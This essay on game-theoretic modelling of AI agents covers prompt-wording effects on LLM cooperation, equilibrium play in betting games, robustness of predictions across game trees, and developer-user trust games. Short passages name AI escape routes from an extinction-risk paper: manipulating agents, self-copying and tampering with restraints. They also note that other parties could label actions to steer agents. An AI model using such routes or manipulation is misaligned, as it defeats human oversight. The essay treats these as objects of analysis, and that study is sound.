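Two papers by Ye, Cao and colleagues examine instructions that researchers might treat as interchangeable. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) presented the first results, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) extended the analysis. Both use the same simulation settings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

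Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Their persona instructions were to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when this persona was written as ordinary prose and 23.0% of the time when it was written as a bulleted list. The experiment also varied how the prompt described the game and how it recorded earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

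| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The record of past rounds was either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics such as each side's cooperation rate. For three of the four models, these choices mattered least. That is reassuring for anyone summarising a long interaction for an agent, though the histories covered ten rounds at most.

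The versions don't all mean exactly the same thing. The prose persona seeks an advantage "while staying competitive", and the list makes this a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive". One description of the game calls cooperation "safer", although a cooperator can end up with 0 and a defector always gets at least 1. Such slips may explain part of the differences, but a fall of 75 points seems far too large for such a slight change in meaning.

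The size of the swing also depends on the opponent. Switching from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and by 75.2 points against another copy with the same persona. Each copy can react to the other's defections, so a small initial difference can grow. Playing against a copy also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini but reduced it for DeepSeek. A developer who tests an agent only against scripted opponents may therefore underestimate how much a prompt edit will matter when agents play each other.

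### Equilibrium play in betting games

The strongest evidence that models can play well comes from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new betting games, so a model can't rely on a memorised solution. The games resemble small versions of poker with extra moves, such as swapping a card or peeking at an opponent's.

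The researchers solved 27 of their 50 games exactly and had ten models play both seats against the equilibrium strategy. Averaged over both seats, no player can beat that strategy, so breaking even is the best possible result. The five frontier models lost 0.004 chips per deal, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the ten by this measure, made a move at least as good as any alternative 99.1% of the time.

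A model can break even without playing the equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, somebody who always chooses rock breaks even against a random opponent but loses every round to one who notices. The models seldom randomised as an equilibrium requires, and the strongest nearly always gave the same answer. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this habit in the top models. That estimate assumes the models otherwise play the equilibrium, so a determined opponent might gain more. The most complex games were also too large to solve.

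When three frontier models played five solved games with a full description of their opponent's program, their results were within sampling error of the best possible. When the program was hidden, GPT-5.4's score fell to 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 0.71, on a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's plan, and these results suggest that the models find this harder than choosing a reply to a plan they know.

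When frontier models depart from equilibrium, it is more likely because the wording affects how they interpret the task than because they can't work out the equilibrium. The betting games and the bare prisoner's dilemmas together make the second explanation hard to argue for. However, the experiments on wording mostly used earlier or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra, and we don't know whether wording affects the newest models as much.

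### Differences between models

Models play differently from each other even when the actions have neutral labels. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, naming the actions with pairs of letters such as J and F. The models behaved similarly to each other in competitive and coordination games. But in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

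Results moved in opposite directions across newer versions of two model families. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. A forecast based on one version could therefore be wrong for a newer one, even if the payoffs and the prompt stay the same.

Some of the spread in cooperation rates could reflect different opponents. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent. The other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. Different opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated.

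The models knew when the game would end, so working backwards from the last round predicts defection in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so it seems to have applied this reasoning to the last round but not carried it back to the start. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten.

Claude Opus 4.5 defected in essentially every one of Cobben and colleagues' single-round games with bare payoffs, but cooperated at least 99% of the time in the first round of Affonso's ten-round games. Both prompts used neutral names for the actions, so the words Cooperate and Defect can't explain the difference. Repetition probably explains it, although the prompts differed in other ways too. This hints that models respond to the shape of the game tree as well as to the wording. But a repeated game has a different payoff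 table from a single round, so the comparison can't show whether models treat equivalent trees alike.

### A test with two equivalent trees

None of these experiments gives a model two strategically equivalent game trees, or a game tree and the payoff table for the same game. The release game would work well for such a test, with one model playing the developer and another playing the regulator.

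In the one-step version, the developer model answers one question with three options: withhold, release with safeguards or release without them. In the two-step version, it first decides whether to release, and it gets a second question about safeguards only if it releases. Both versions have the same payoffs, action names and background text, and the regulator model has the same information and options.

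The main measurement would be how often the developer withholds. Different theories make different predictions.

| Theory | Withholding in the one-step tree | Withholding in the two-step tree |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | Allowed | Never |
| Proper equilibrium | Never | Never |
| Random choice at each question | One time in three | One time in two |

The second question should make withholding more common if the models choose carelessly among whatever options they see, and less common or no different if they reason backwards. The experimenter should also record how often the regulator restricts a release, and whether it estimates at least a 75% chance that safeguards are missing, which is the level that would justify a restriction.

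A table version could use either the reduced table, which lists three plans for the developer, or the full table of the two-step tree, which lists four, two of which begin with withholding. Comparing results from the two tables would show whether models react to duplicate plans. People reacted slightly to them in the centipede experiment.

The second question has to come in the same conversation, with the first answer still visible. If a fresh copy of the model answered it without knowing the first answer, the experiment would also change what the player remembers, and arguably the number of players.

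The two-step version also uses more text and an extra message, either of which might affect the answers. A useful control would be a single question that lists "withhold" separately and groups the other two options under the heading "release". If this grouping produced the same change as the two-step version, the layout of the options would be a more likely cause than the sequence of decisions.

About 400 games per tree would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but it would be better to spread them across 50 versions of the prompt, use each version with both trees, and shuffle the order of the options. Running one prompt 400 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but the results on personas show that this estimate may be a poor guide to how the model plays under another.

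### Why wording and trees need separate tests

A wording effect is a difference in a model's behavior between two texts that describe the same game tree. A tree effect is a difference in its behavior between two trees that remains when the wording is held constant. The invented rates of withholding below show how easily an experimenter could confuse the two.

| | One-step tree | Two-step tree |
|---|---|---|
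| Wording A | 20% | 10% |
| Wording B | 60% | 50% |

The wording changes the rate of withholding by 40 points, and the tree changes it by 10. If an experimenter used wording A for the one-step tree and wording B for the two-step tree, withholding would appear to rise from 20% to 50%. The experimenter would conclude that the second question makes developers more cautious, although it makes them less cautious with either wording.

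If only the wording matters, redrawing the game tree doesn't help an analyst. The practical response is to test the agent on the prompts it will actually receive, including text written by other parties. That text is a security concern as well as a source of error. If calling an action "Cooperate" makes an agent choose it, a trading partner can give that name to any offer that favors the partner. Editing a prompt can also accidentally remove a wording effect, so a forecast may need to be rechecked after each edit.

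A tree effect should last longer, because it would persist when the wording changes. It would also matter a great deal for deployed agents, since the software around a model often splits one decision into several calls or combines several decisions into one. A developer might find, for example, that an agent includes safeguards more often when the software prompts for each one separately. To predict such an agent's behavior, an analyst would have to draw the tree from the actual sequence of calls and the information available to the model at each call.

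## Testing a prediction across many possible trees

An analyst outside the company often can't find out the order of moves or what each side knew at each point. The payoffs may be easier to estimate. The analyst can then work out which outcomes could arise in at least one tree with those payoffs, and rule out the rest.

### A limit that holds in every tree

Suppose we know the payoff of each outcome in the trust game but not the game's tree, and we assume only that the user can always refuse. The user then has a plan that gives them 0 whatever the developer does. In any Nash equilibrium, the user gets at least 0 on average, because a user who expected less would switch to that plan.

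Let t be the probability that the user ends up trusting the system, and let u be the share of trusted systems that are unsafe. The user's average payoff is

t × [50(1 − u) − 100u] = t(50 − 150u).

If the user ever trusts, this is at least 0 only when u is at most 1/3. So at most one third of trusted systems can be unsafe, whoever moves first and whatever the user sees. The developer gets t(10 + 15u) on average, which can't exceed 15.

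The equilibria in earlier sections stay within this limit. About 2.2% of trusted systems are unsafe with the test that is wrong one time in ten, and about 4.3% are unsafe with inspection at a cost of 10. With the auditor who certifies only that the developer followed instructions, exactly one third of trusted systems are unsafe.

The limit is necessary but not sufficient for an outcome to be possible. In the original tree, for instance, refusal is the only equilibrium outcome, although the limit allows a great deal of trust. How much of the permitted range is possible depends on which trees the analyst considers. If those include the auditor and a public coin toss that selects which tree to play, every outcome within the limit can arise in the trust game. Without such devices the range is smaller, and in other games a payoff limit of this kind can be much too loose.

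The assumption about refusal also needs checking. If a firm loses 20 by refusing because its competitors all use AI, it will accept a larger share of unsafe systems, up to 70/150, or about 47%. If the harm falls on bystanders and the user gets nothing from an unsafe system, the firm will accept any share.

### Every outcome that some tree could produce

Doval and Ely (2020), in *Sequential Information Design*, work out the full set of outcomes for games in general. They assume that the analyst knows the payoffs but not the order of moves or the players' information, while the players know which tree they are in. Makris and Renou solve the related problem in which the analyst is unsure only of the players' information.

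Doval and Ely avoid searching through endless possible trees by replacing them with one standard kind. In this kind of tree, chance picks an order of moves and privately recommends an action to each player on that player's turn. The recommendation can depend on what earlier players did. An outcome is possible if the players would want to follow the recommendations that lead to it. They call their main concept "coordinated equilibrium" and give stricter versions for analysts who want to apply a refinement. They prove that the players never need to randomise and that chance needs to move only once, at the start.

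An example in Doval and Ely's supplement shows how wide the range of possible outcomes can be when the tree is unknown. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 10 and leaves the other with −10. Suppose chance decides who moves first, and neither player learns the order. Each player's recommendation is to cooperate, unless the other has already defected.

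When player 1 is advised to cooperate, it is the first mover with probability p. In that case, defecting would make player 2 defect too, and player 1 would get 0 instead of 5. If player 1 is second, player 2 has already cooperated, and player 1 would get 10 instead of 5 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore best for player 1 if 5p ≥ 5(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/2. The same reasoning for player 2 requires 1 − p ≥ 1/2. A fair coin satisfies both conditions, so both players can cooperate in a single round without a contract.

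If we raise the lone defector's payoff from 10 to 11, the conditions become 5p ≥ 6(1 − p) and 5(1 − p) ≥ 6p, and no value of p satisfies both. Cooperation with certainty is then impossible in every tree that Doval and Ely consider. A payoff limit would not have ruled it out, because cooperation gives each player 5, which is more than the 0 each can guarantee.

The same calculation applies to Salib and Goldstein's table of conflict between humanity and AI, in which a side that attacks loses 2000 if the other side can still retaliate and gains 2000 if the other has already held back. Hiding the order of moves can therefore produce peace in a single round, which is impossible when both sides know the order. But this works only if each side is exactly as likely to move first as second, so nobody should rely on it. If a lone attack were worth 4000 instead of 5000, peace would be possible with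 any probability of moving first between 1/3 and 2/3.

Doval and Ely leave out three kinds of tree, and these exclusions matter a good deal for AI.

- **Delegation.** One player's move may not settle another player's action. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma can promise to copy whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then gets 5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both cooperate, even if a lone defector would get a million.
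- **Not knowing your own action.** A player who makes a move that fixes their action must know which action it is. A developer who commits to a random process that yields a safe system two times in three breaks this rule.
- **Partial commitment.** A player may not give up some actions while leaving others open.

For the last of these, the supplement uses a game very like the entry game that illustrated forward induction.

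| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1: M** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Suppose player 1 can publicly give up T, after which a coin toss decides who leads. The result is M and L if player 1 leads, and B and R if player 2 leads. Player 1 gets 3 on average, more than the 2 from T, so player 1 gives up T and B is played half the time. Without the partial commitment, player 1 would never follow a recommendation to play B, because T would still be available and would give 2 instead of 1.

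An AI agent might be able to do all of these things. Its published code could contain a rule to cooperate if the other side does, and a developer could remove some of its abilities but not others. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how well safety proposals hold up under different equilibrium concepts and modelling assumptions. It suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow for AIs that can credibly signal a commitment. Before using Doval and Ely's result to rule out an outcome, an analyst should check that the players have no such devices.

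### When the players are unsure of the tree too

Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, found that further uncertainty can make predictions more precise. In their model, the players know the payoffs but may be unsure whether anyone sees anyone else's move, or whether the other players are sure about this.

In their leading example, with the options renamed, Ann and Bob each choose A, B or C, and get nothing unless they match. Matching on A gives Ann 4 and Bob 2, matching on B gives Ann 2 and Bob 4, and matching on C gives each of them 1. If they choose simultaneously and are certain of this, any of the three is reasonable.

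Now suppose they do choose simultaneously and both know it, but Bob thinks Ann is sure he will see her choice. He expects her to pick A, as anyone would who moved first and was seen, so he picks A. If Ann knows that Bob thinks this way, she picks A too. If Bob knows that she knows, he has the same reason to pick A, and so on. Even if Ann and Bob agree through a hundred layers of "I think that you think" that neither sees the other's choice, a doubt at the next layer still makes A the only reasonable choice.

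Doubts about whether Ann will see Bob's choice lead to B in the same way. Neither kind of doubt leads to C, because neither player would choose C as a visible first mover. Penta and Zuazo-Garin contrast this with doubts about payoffs. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz had shown in 2007 that if players may have doubts about every payoff, such a chain can start from any of the three options, so none can safely be ruled out. With doubts about who sees what, a chain can start only from an option that a visible first mover would choose.

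If everybody knows that Bob moves later and that Ann can't see his choice, only the chain leading to A remains. Ann then has the advantage of a first mover even though Bob can't see her move. This holds for almost all the beliefs the players might have, in a class of games that includes many coordination games. It may help explain why the students in Rapoport's experiment favoured the first mover's preferred option when they knew the order but not the moves. Kreps described the same tendency among his students at Stanford in 1990. Penta and Zuazo-Garin suggest only that people may behave as if they reasoned through a hundred layers, not that they actually do so.

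The trust game lies outside this class, because a trusted, safe system is not an equilibrium when the two sides choose simultaneously. If the developer moves first and the user can't see its choice, a user who thinks the developer expects to be seen will expect a safe system and trust it. A developer who knows that this user will trust the system without seeing it will build an unsafe one. A user who foresees that will refuse. This chain of reasoning switches from trust to refusal after two steps, and a developer who expects refusal is indifferent between the two systems. So a rumour that users can see inside a model won't produce lasting trust, though it might well settle which of two technical standards a pair of companies adopts.

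### Small doubts about payoffs

Refinements such as subgame perfection rule out some equilibria based on the payoffs the analyst wrote down. In 1988 Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine asked whether it is reasonable to rule out an equilibrium in one game if the analyst couldn't rule it out in almost identical games.

In the release game's two-step tree, subgame perfection rejected "withhold, restrict", but that prediction can survive a small change to the tree. Suppose 1% of developers do best by releasing without safeguards whatever the regulator does. If ordinary developers withhold, every release comes from this 1%. The regulator gets 1 by restricting such a release and 0 by accepting it, so it restricts. An ordinary developer would then get 1 by releasing with safeguards and 2 by withholding, so it withholds. No one gains by changing strategy, and no refinement can rule out this equilibrium,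 because the regulator's belief about who releases is correct.

The same is true if the share of unusual developers is one in a million, so a tiny doubt about payoffs brings back the outcome that the two-step tree seemed to exclude. The better equilibrium, in which ordinary developers release with safeguards and the regulator accepts, also remains. The kind of doubt matters more than its size. When some other developers always release with safeguards, the regulator restricts only if the developers who never use them are at least three times as common.

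*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) examines what an analyst can still rule out after admitting such doubts. A prediction is robust if it never excludes a choice that would be reasonable for players whose beliefs are very close to the assumed ones. Earlier work on games with several moves mostly allowed doubts about nearly all the payoffs. A player can then explain any surprising move as the sensible choice of someone with unusual payoffs, so the analyst can rule out very little.

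Wang lets the analyst specify which doubts are possible. Under forward induction, players assume that a surprising move is rational if it can be. Wang proves that this is a robust way to narrow the predictions, though it stops narrowing them if every payoff is in doubt. A regulator who is certain that safeguards benefit every developer should conclude that a surprise release has them, but can't conclude this if they might be ruinously expensive for some developers. The method also covers doubts about whether private information is private, and it extends Penta and Zuazo-Garin's analysis to players who may see only part of a move.

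### What a model is for

These results show how far a prediction depends on the tree, but they don't settle what the tree should represent. The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that a game should describe how the players perceive their situation, which may differ from its physical rules. Battigalli and colleagues warn that only a first mover can worry about spies, which fits this view because players may perceive two trees with the same rules differently.

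When users misperceive the risk, the actual risk can exceed the limit of one third, because the limit applies to the risk they think they are taking. Suppose users read "certified" as "safe", when the certificate means only that the company followed its own policy, and the policy yields a safe system 40% of the time. The users expect 50 and trust every system, but they get 50 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.6 = −40 on average. The difficulty with Rubinstein's approach is that an analyst can read a company's policy but has to guess how its customers interpret it, and could use a convenient guess to explain almost anything.

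Kovařík recommends the "simplest accurate-enough model", meaning the simplest one that predicts well enough for the question at hand. A model that is good enough for one question may be useless for another. In the package-delivery story behind the trust game, it doesn't matter whether the courier laughs while throwing the package away, but it matters a great deal whether the customer is the courier's mother. Sometimes even the simplest adequate model is too complicated to solve, so researchers study an even simpler version instead.

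Kovařík therefore warns against two mistakes. The first is trusting an oversimplified model. Researchers often know that their model leaves out something important but don't say so in the paper, and readers take its predictions at face value. The second is being blinded by a familiar model, as when a game theorist treats identical twins as opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. The basic game people write down depends largely on how somebody described the problem and which textbooks they have read. Kovařík's remedy is to ask which real cases a model is meant to describe, then start from one of those cases and see whether it leads back to the same model.

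Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) make a more pessimistic argument in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine what a formal model would need to contain to test one common argument for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

By their account, concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic building blocks of the model, because part of the argument is that people can't define them precisely. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings, and extinction must be a possible outcome. The AI must also have some way around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it or doing something its designers didn't foresee. The modellers must have tried to represent reality accurately. For a rigorous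 analysis, experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove them nearly optimal.

Each requirement seems to make the model more complicated, but the last one is that the model be simple. Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, since running experiments instead could mean building the dangerous system. They give a model with two actions, "help" and "harm", as an extreme example of an uninformative one. Most games in the literature on AI strategy fall well short of these requirements. The trust game's actions, "safe" and "unsafe", are no more informative, and the off-switch game reduces everything the supervisor cares about to a single number, U.

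This seems right as a warning against drawing conclusions about extinction from two-by-two tables, but it is less convincing as a reason to despair of modeling in general. Nobody has proved that a model meeting all the conditions must be unsolvable, and the three researchers themselves suggest that the problem might split into parts simple enough to study separately. The conditions also come from one argument about extinction, so a model of whether customers will trust a product doesn't have to meet them.

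The same paper contains a good defence of simple models. In its example, Alice has built a rocket, and Bob argues that it will miss the Moon because it is aimed at the Moon's current position, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A crude calculation can test Bob's argument without predicting where the rocket will end up, but it must include the Moon's motion, the rocket's travel time and the Moon's diameter. Even if Bob's argument fails, the rocket may still miss for some other reason.

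Used this way, a game tests an argument about a mechanism and doesn't forecast anything. The inspection game shows what is wrong with the claim that cheap inspection will make every developer honest, because users who expect honesty have a reason to stop inspecting. It doesn't give us a reason to expect 10% of real systems to be unsafe. Even a mechanism can depend on the tree, and this one disappears if the user visibly pays an auditor in advance. Anyone who offers a model as an illustration should therefore say which order of moves the mechanism depends on.

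### From a description to a tree

Language models could make it much easier to build many trees from one description, if they build them correctly. Deng, Wang and Savani's system achieved a perfect score with GPT-4o, but that score counts a game as solved if at least one of five attempts was correct, and the full results are weaker.

| GPT-4o with the full method | Players see every move | Some moves or information hidden |
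|---|---|---|
| Games right at least once in five attempts | 7 of 7 | 11 of 11 |
| Games right in all five attempts | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 |
| Correct attempts in total | 35 of 35 | 40 of 55 |

All the errors were in games with hidden moves or information, where about one attempt in four was wrong. This matters for the trust game, where the hidden information decides whether the user trusts. Four of five attempts at Bagwell's game of noisy observation were right, but only two of five were right for a game with an absentminded player. Deng and colleagues checked the trees by hand, and an analyst with a new problem would have to do the same to know which attempt to keep.

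Simple games are easier to translate into formal logic. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), GPT-4o's translations were valid code 98% of the time and had the right meaning 88% of the time. Nearly all the descriptions were of two-by-two games with simultaneous moves. Deng and colleagues' system later translated all 112 descriptions correctly, 102 of them at the first attempt and the rest at the second.

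The same weakness with hidden information appears in larger games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and five sample plays, and had it write a program that reproduces the game. It wrote correct programs for all five games in which players see everything. For the five games with hidden cards or values, four of the programs correctly predicted at least 98% of moves in new plays, but the one for gin rummy predicted only about three-quarters.

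A second program had to guess what information might be hidden from a player. In a bargaining game, its guesses fitted the player's observations 100% of the time when the sample plays revealed the hidden information, and 67% of the time when they didn't. In gin rummy, the rate fell from 54% to 10%. An analyst studying a company from outside usually faces the second situation, because they see the moves but never learn what each side knew.

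Mistakes can also be hard to notice. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models worked from formal rules that sometimes left out a constraint by accident. The models filled in the missing constraint without mentioning it. Readers often want this, but it is unhelpful when the analyst needs to know about the gap. If a policy document doesn't say whether a developer can change its system after an audit, and a model treats the change as impossible without saying so, that assumption determines the prediction.

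Software can also make the choice in advance. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) built a system in which GPT-5 agents take turns constructing a tree and a program solves it by working backwards. Since the players always alternate and see earlier moves, the system can't represent a developer who builds in secret. They tested a different part of their software, so there are no accuracy figures for the trees.

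All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but better models won't supply facts that the description leaves out. Asking a model for several trees that fit the text, along with the sentence that supports each assumption, may be more useful than asking for the one correct tree.

### A procedure for checking a prediction

An analyst who has a prediction from one tree can check it as follows.

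1. Write down the outcome payoffs, and who can refuse to take part.
2. List what the description leaves open about the order of moves, what each side sees, whether anyone can reverse a move, what the players remember and who counts as one player.
3. Draw a tree for each plausible answer, and find all the equilibria of each tree.
4. Report what the equilibria have in common. For everything else, name the assumption that changes it.
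5. Change the payoffs slightly, or add a few players with unusual payoffs, and see whether the conclusions survive.

For the trust game, steps 3 and 4 give the following results. The table leaves out equilibria that aren't subgame perfect.

| Assumption | Equilibrium outcomes | Unsafe share of trusted systems |
|---|---|---|
| User learns nothing about the system | Refusal | no trusted systems |
| User sees a finished system | Trust | 0% |
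| User sees a test that is wrong 10% of the time | Refusal, or usually trust | 2.2% |
| User can inspect the system at a cost of 10 | Refusal, or usually trust | 4.3% |
| Same, but the system can randomise unpredictably | Refusal | no trusted systems |
| Auditor certifies only that the developer followed instructions | Refusal, or trust | up to 33% |

In every row, the user gets at least 0 on average, and no more than a third of trusted systems are unsafe. The rows differ in whether the user ever trusts a system. In these trees, the user does so only if they learn something that depends on what the developer actually did and the developer can't change the system afterwards.

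Step 5 weakens the results in the rows with a test or an inspection, because proper equilibrium no longer rules out refusal there if a safe system costs slightly more to build. The result in the second row doesn't depend on this.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effects of combinations. For example, unpredictable randomness makes inspection useless in the trust game unless the user can also commit to a strict standard. Five open questions with two answers each give 32 possible trees. Testing the original tree, each change alone, and each pair of changes takes 16 trees, which is manageable for games of this size.

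The list will still reflect the analyst's habits. A result like Doval and Ely's is a useful check because it covers every tree of the kinds it allows, including those the analyst didn't think of. It also helps to show the list to someone who knows how the company works and ask what is missing. For the trust game, an engineer might point out that the developer updates its model every week, which changes the prediction back to refusal.
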